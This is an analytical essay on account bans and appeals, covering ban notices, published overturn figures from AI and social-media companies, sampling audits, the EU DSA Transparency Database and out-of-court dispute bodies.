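Companies often object that detailed reasons teach offenders how to avoid detection. If the network tells a spammer that posting one link in 24 groups triggered the ban, the spammer can post in 20 groups next time. Someone running 500 accounts can compare the notices and work out the rule. The worry is most serious when detection relies on something the offender hasn't noticed, such as a payment card shared by several accounts.

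Offenders can do this kind of testing even if the company doesn't explain its bans, because the ban itself reveals information. For example, a spammer can post at different rates from 50 accounts and see which ones survive. But a detailed notice makes the testing faster and easier, and it can show which of several signals mattered. How much it helps depends on the signal, so a company that raises this objection should be able to say which detail would help an offender, and how.

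The Digital Services Act already makes some allowance for the problem. It exempts bulk spam from the statement of reasons, requires a service to reveal who reported the content only where strictly necessary, and requires only as much precision as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. In the Amsterdam case, however, the court did not accept Uber's claim of trade secrets as a sufficient reason to refuse the drivers an explanation.

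A company can also keep a full record internally and send the user a shorter notice. For account 80317, the notice could list the 24 posts, identify the rule and state that software made the decision, but omit the score, threshold and version number. The volunteer already knows what the posts said, so listing them reveals little, yet it is enough for the volunteer to reply that they were flood warnings. A spammer who sent 50 messages would learn a bit more, because a list of only 24 suggests that the other 26 passed the filter.

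The shorter notice works less well when the mistake is in the information the company withholds. Suppose a student and a ring of fraudsters use the same public library computer, and the network bans her because of the shared device. The network tells her the reason is "coordinated inauthentic activity" but doesn't mention the computer, so that the ring doesn't learn to switch machines. The student could easily explain that the computer is in a library, but she doesn't know it led to the ban. A reviewer with the full record sees only a shared device, which looks like good evidence.

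An outside reviewer could help by examining the confidential record and asking the student neutral questions, such as where she usually logs in. Article 21 requires platforms to engage with outside bodies in good faith but doesn't give those bodies the power to demand the record. The Platform Work Directive requires that courts have that power in disputes over gig work. But a lawsuit can cost more than the account is worth, and a courier who needs to pay this month's rent can't wait for a judge to inspect the evidence.

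## What published ban and appeal figures show

Courts and regulators see only the bans that somebody brings to them. Outsiders who want to know how often a company's bans are wrong overall mostly depend on the company's published totals of accounts banned, appeals received and appeals that succeeded.

### Anthropic's bans, appeals and overturns

Anthropic publishes these totals for each half-year on its Transparency Hub. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and its August 2025 update reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The total rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, as Anthropic (2026) reported in January, and to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the company's July update. The rates in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

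| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals | Overturns per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 0.37 |

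Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each grew almost eightfold, while overturns grew about 25-fold. If reviewers had granted appeals at the earlier rate, the 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 overturns instead of 42,000.

Anthropic does not explain the difference, which could have several causes. A faulty rule may have banned many innocent users at once, as version 41 did. Reviewers may have received better evidence and caught mistakes they would previously have missed. Anthropic may also have become more willing to give people a second chance. The first explanation would mean that bans became less accurate, but the other two would not necessarily mean that.

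Anthropic calls its count of reversed bans "appeal overturns", so the count might not include accounts that the company reopened without waiting for appeals. In 2025 the company described its bans as penalties for breaking the Usage Policy. Since January 2026 its description has also covered the terms of service and the Supported Region Policy, which concerns where people may use Claude. The later ban totals may include kinds of ban that the earlier totals left out, although the wording changed before the large rise in 2026.

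Anthropic also does not break down the bans by rule. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material. Even if every report led to a separate ban, those bans would be only about 0.13 per cent of the total. Readers cannot tell how many of the other bans were for spam, fraud or using Claude from an unsupported country, or whether the overturned bans came mainly from one of these groups.

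### Figures from other companies

OpenAI's main figures page, *Trust & transparency*, gives the number of government requests for data and of child-safety reports (126,597 in the first half of 2026), but no total for bans or appeals. The company publishes its European moderation counts in separate data files. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI files warnings under "suspension" of the service, and that one piece of content can produce several counted actions. A total of the suspensions would therefore include people who never lost access.

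In its European report for 2024, OpenAI described a system that tracks each account's violations, sends automatic warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. According to the company, people had typically reviewed the individual violations, and a person reviewed each appeal. The report describes how OpenAI trains and checks its reviewers but gives no error rate for closed accounts. In June 2026, users reported that their appeals were refused within seconds, which is hard to reconcile with human review unless OpenAI has changed its procedure since 2024.

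Meta publishes an estimate of its mistakes in enforcing rules on content, but the estimate does not cover accounts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision", the share of enforcement actions that were correct, at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. About nine in every 100 actions on Facebook were therefore mistakes. According to Meta's *Precision*, staff estimate this share by sampling content the company acted on and labelling whether each item broke the rules.

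Nobody can calculate an error rate for bans from the published figures, because an account may lose access after several strikes, and mistaken strikes tend to fall on the same accounts. If a classifier wrongly flags one of a nurse's posts about breast cancer, it will probably wrongly flag the next one too, while a scammer's ten strikes may all be correct.

A company's error rate depends on whether it divides its mistaken removals by all content or only by the content it removed. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content on Facebook and Instagram. The share of removals that were mistaken, which matters more to a person whose post was removed, can be much higher. For example, if a platform removes 1 per cent of all posts and 9 per cent of those removals are mistakes, it has wrongly removed 0.09 per cent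 of all posts.

Platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through internal complaints under the Digital Services Act, according to European Commission figures cited in *Dvije godine DSA-a*, a news report by the Croatian outlet tportal. The total includes decisions about posts as well as accounts. Anthropic's overturn rate is lower, at 10.6 per cent, but a low rate can also come from reviewers rejecting good appeals, so the difference does not show that Anthropic is three times as accurate as the average platform.

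### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

To get from overturns to false bans, one needs to know how many wrongly banned users appeal and how many of their appeals succeed. If every overturn corrects a mistake, the calculation is:

`false bans = overturns / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)`

Anthropic has published neither share. The next table applies three invented pairs to its 42,000 overturns.

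| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Implied false bans | Share of 11.4 million bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 90% | 93,000 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |

All three rows are consistent with Anthropic's totals, though the highest estimate is 20 times the lowest. The true number could even be below 42,000, because reviewers sometimes forgive a real violation or reopen an account by mistake.

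The Trust and Safety Professional Association, a body for people who do moderation work, explains in *User Appeals* that people who appeal usually believe they did nothing wrong and care about the outcome. It considers deliberate offenders unlikely to appeal. Appealed bans would then include a higher share of mistakes than other bans, so applying Anthropic's 10.6 per cent to all its bans, as if everyone were equally likely to appeal, would overstate the error rate.

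The association gives no figures for this, and it may not hold everywhere. A spammer with 500 accounts has good reason to appeal if a program can submit all 500 appeals. Someone who used a chat assistant twice may respond to a false ban by opening an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

The design of the appeal form also affects who appeals. TSPA notes that many more people appeal when they only have to press a button, even if they have little chance of success. A longer form discourages people who don't think the account is worth the effort or who doubt that anyone will listen. On r/pics, about 70 per cent of the users who received the longer form gave up. A company could therefore change its overturn rate by redesigning the form, without changing how accurate its bans are.

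Appeal reviewers also make mistakes, often the same ones made in the original decision. Many companies use the same tools and staff for both, which keeps decisions consistent, but if the review screen didn't show relevant context the first time, it probably won't on appeal. Some systems also reject appeals without considering the merits, for example because the appeal arrived late or a more severe penalty makes it irrelevant. If the rules have changed since the ban, reviewers often apply the new ones, so the overturn rate can jump even if every original decision was correct under the old rules.

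### Auditing a random sample of bans

A company with a good audit log can estimate its error rate without relying on who appeals. Suppose the social network banned 200,000 accounts last year. A program picks 1,000 of those bans at random from the log. Reviewers who took no part in the original decisions then examine the saved posts and the rule that applied at the time, and find that 50 of the bans were false. With `p` for the share of false bans and `n` for the size of the sample, the estimate is:

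`p = 50 / 1,000 = 0.05`

`standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069`

`95% margin = 1.96 × 0.0069 ≈ 0.014`

The network can estimate its error rate at 5 per cent, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. If it repeated the audit many times with new samples, about 95 per cent of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. The estimate implies that about 10,000 of last year's 200,000 bans were false, with a range from 7,200 to 12,800. The reviewers would have to examine 4,000 bans to halve the margin.

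The sample has to come from the log, which keeps reversed bans. A list of currently disabled accounts would leave out every account the network has already restored, so the estimate would exclude known mistakes.

Missing evidence can make the share of false bans more uncertain than a small sample does. Suppose no evidence survives for 100 bans in a sample of 1,000, and reviewers find 50 false bans among the other 900. The share of false bans in the sample is 5 per cent if all 100 were correct and 15 per cent if all 100 were false. A larger sample does not narrow this range if evidence is missing just as often.

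Even a low rate of auditor error can substantially inflate the count of mistaken bans, because most of the bans auditors review are correct. If 950 of 1,000 bans are correct and auditors wrongly label 2 per cent of those as mistaken, they add 19 false mistakes to the 50 real ones. Meta acknowledges that its labellers sometimes err. It may have two people review the same item, with a third to decide if they disagree.

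An overall rate can also hide a serious problem with one rule. Suppose 180,000 of the network's bans are for spam, of which 1 per cent are false, and 20,000 are for threats, of which 20 per cent are false. That makes 1,800 false bans for spam and 4,000 for threats, or 2.9 per cent overall. A manager who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to look at threats. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes how the company avoids this problem for content by estimating precision separately for each type of violation, multiplying each error rate by the number of actions of that type, and adding up the results. If its log recorded the rule behind each ban, the network could do the same, and could sample extra threat bans so that the estimate for threats was not based on only 100 cases.

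### The EU's public database

Outsiders cannot draw such a sample from a company's private log. The nearest public substitute is the DSA Transparency Database, to which online platforms in the EU must submit their statements of reasons. *Automated Transparency* (2024) describes the database as revolutionary because earlier company reports gave only totals, often covering six months or more, and revealed little about individual decisions.

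*Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that each entry is a statement of reasons in a fixed format, without personal data. A researcher can count account suspensions for fraud, for example, but can't see the post behind a suspension to judge whether the platform was right. The entry also has no field for a classifier's score or the account's prior state.

The European Commission's *Search “Statements of reasons”* page shows the platform, type of restriction, category of violation and date for each statement. It covers only the last six months of submissions, so someone who discovered a faulty rule a year later could not use it to find the resulting bans. Users can export 1,000 results at a time, and researchers can run larger searches through a separate interface.

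An early audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), examined all 353 million entries that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The platforms met the legal requirements, but most left out important optional details. The audit also found widespread inconsistencies and raised doubts about the reliability of the platforms' self-reported data.

According to research summarised in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their own reports but marked no action in the database as fully automated. Their database entries therefore could not be used to compare bans by software with bans by people.

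Some entries also arrive late. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) tracked submissions during the second half of 2025. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days. Pinterest submitted nothing for 16 days in October but caught up the following week, and Facebook and Instagram missed two days in July. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually reported decisions on the day they made them.

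When platforms submit records promptly, the database could help outsiders notice a sudden wave of suspensions, but they would still have to ask the platform what caused it. They might also miss some waves. For example, if the network had relied on the exemption for bulk spam, the database might have had no record of version 41's suspensions.

### Results from outside dispute bodies

Outside dispute bodies can ask for the evidence that the database lacks. Eleven certified bodies now operate in the EU, all free to users, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. One of them, based in Ireland, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results of the 10,285 it decided:

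| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user because the platform supplied no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Decision for the user after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Decision for the platform after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88 per cent of these cases when default decisions are included, and 59 per cent of the cases in which the dispute body examined the content. The dispute body makes default decisions without examining the content, so they don't show whether the platform was right. Only the 59 per cent figure is evidence about the quality of moderation, and most of the cases behind it concerned posts that platforms had left up.

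More than 5,000 disputes over suspended accounts fell within Appeals Centre Europe's remit, but it received enough material to review fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. The centre overturned 35 per cent of the suspensions it could review.

That 35 per cent is weak evidence about other suspensions, because the cases are not a random sample. People chose to bring them, and platforms then supplied evidence for only a few. If platforms find it easier to send evidence for well-documented bans, mistakes may be more common among the rest. The body also excludes disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation and child sexual abuse material, so it could not have helped many of the Meta users accused of child exploitation.

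Even when the body reviews a ban, it may examine only some of the decisions behind it. It asks for the last piece of content that led to the suspension. If an account was suspended after five strikes, the fifth may be correct even though the second and third were mistakes.

Some platforms say they cannot find the content, or send the text of the user's profile instead. Others refuse to supply it, arguing that they closed the account over the user's "behaviour", which they consider outside the Act's dispute system. ODS Network, a group of the dispute bodies, objects in *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026) that this argument has excluded thousands of cases, including bans for repeatedly posting forbidden content. The paper reproduces one refusal that cites Meta's "account integrity and authenticity" policies without naming the specific rule or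 the evidence.

The group accepts that some behaviour falls outside the system, such as logging in from a blocked device. The student who shared a library computer with fraudsters might therefore have no case, even though she did nothing wrong. For other disputes, the group wants platforms to always supply the times, a unique identifier, the grounds for the action and the unaltered original content. A service that had kept the volunteer's record could send all four within minutes.

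It is harder to tell whether the platforms lack such records or are withholding them. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that some platforms struggle to track a decision through their own systems and to assemble an account's enforcement history. These writers have a stake in the answer, since some work for User Rights, a German dispute body, and the rest for Tremau, which sells moderation software. But their explanation fits the platforms' own statements that they cannot locate content.

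User Rights has had similar difficulties. It decided 66 per cent of disputes over restricted content on the basis of missing information, counting only disputes where it expected to receive the content. It also tracks final outcomes, which do not always match its recommendations, so a user can win a dispute and stay banned. The two matched in almost 90 per cent of cases of all kinds at TikTok, but in about 13 per cent at Meta's platforms. Users got what they had asked for in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok and in below 7 per cent at Meta's platforms.

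The bodies have a financial interest because platforms pay them whether or not the user wins. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this arrangement rewards the number of cases over the quality of decisions, and they call for research into its effects. Appeals Centre Europe publishes reviewed cases and default decisions separately, so readers can at least see how many cases it actually examined.

### Individual appeals and system-wide audits

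In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the law professor Evelyn Douek criticises the reliance on appeals, and better-run dispute bodies would not answer her criticism. She argues that companies make too many decisions, often millions, for moderation to work as a series of small trials in which someone applies a rule to a post and a higher authority corrects any mistake. The most important choices come earlier, when a company designs its software, divides up its staff and decides which kinds of mistake it will accept. Correcting results one at a time leaves those choices unchanged, so she wants regulators to look at the whole system.

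If the owners of the 10,000 accounts that version 41 wrongly disabled appealed at the rate Anthropic reports, about 3.5 appeals per 100 bans, the network would receive about 350 appeals. Even if it granted every one, about 9,650 people would remain banned. One engineer who found the faulty threshold could restore all the accounts.

Defenders of appeals reply that individual cases, taken together, can expose a faulty system. In *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, gives the example of three organisations that submitted more than 1,000 disputes about posts platforms had left up. His staff disagreed with the platform on 68 per cent of the posts they reviewed, which confirmed failures the organisations had already complained about. Hughes has reason to stress the value of his centre's work. The organisations also chose which posts to submit,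 so a regulator can use their disputes to decide where to look for failures, but not to estimate how common those failures are.

A random audit can measure how common false bans are, but it depends on the same records as an appeal. Without the saved posts and rule versions, an auditor could count the network's 200,000 bans but not find the 50 false ones in the sample or trace them to a common cause. Douek's objection is a reason to stop treating appeals as the main safeguard, but a record of each ban is still necessary.

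An audit also cannot replace appeals. After checking its 1,000 bans, the network can restore 50 accounts, but roughly 9,950 other people are probably still banned by mistake. A query can find those banned under the same faulty version of a rule, but it will not find the student in the library, who needs a person to look at her case because she was banned under a rule that works well for almost everyone else.
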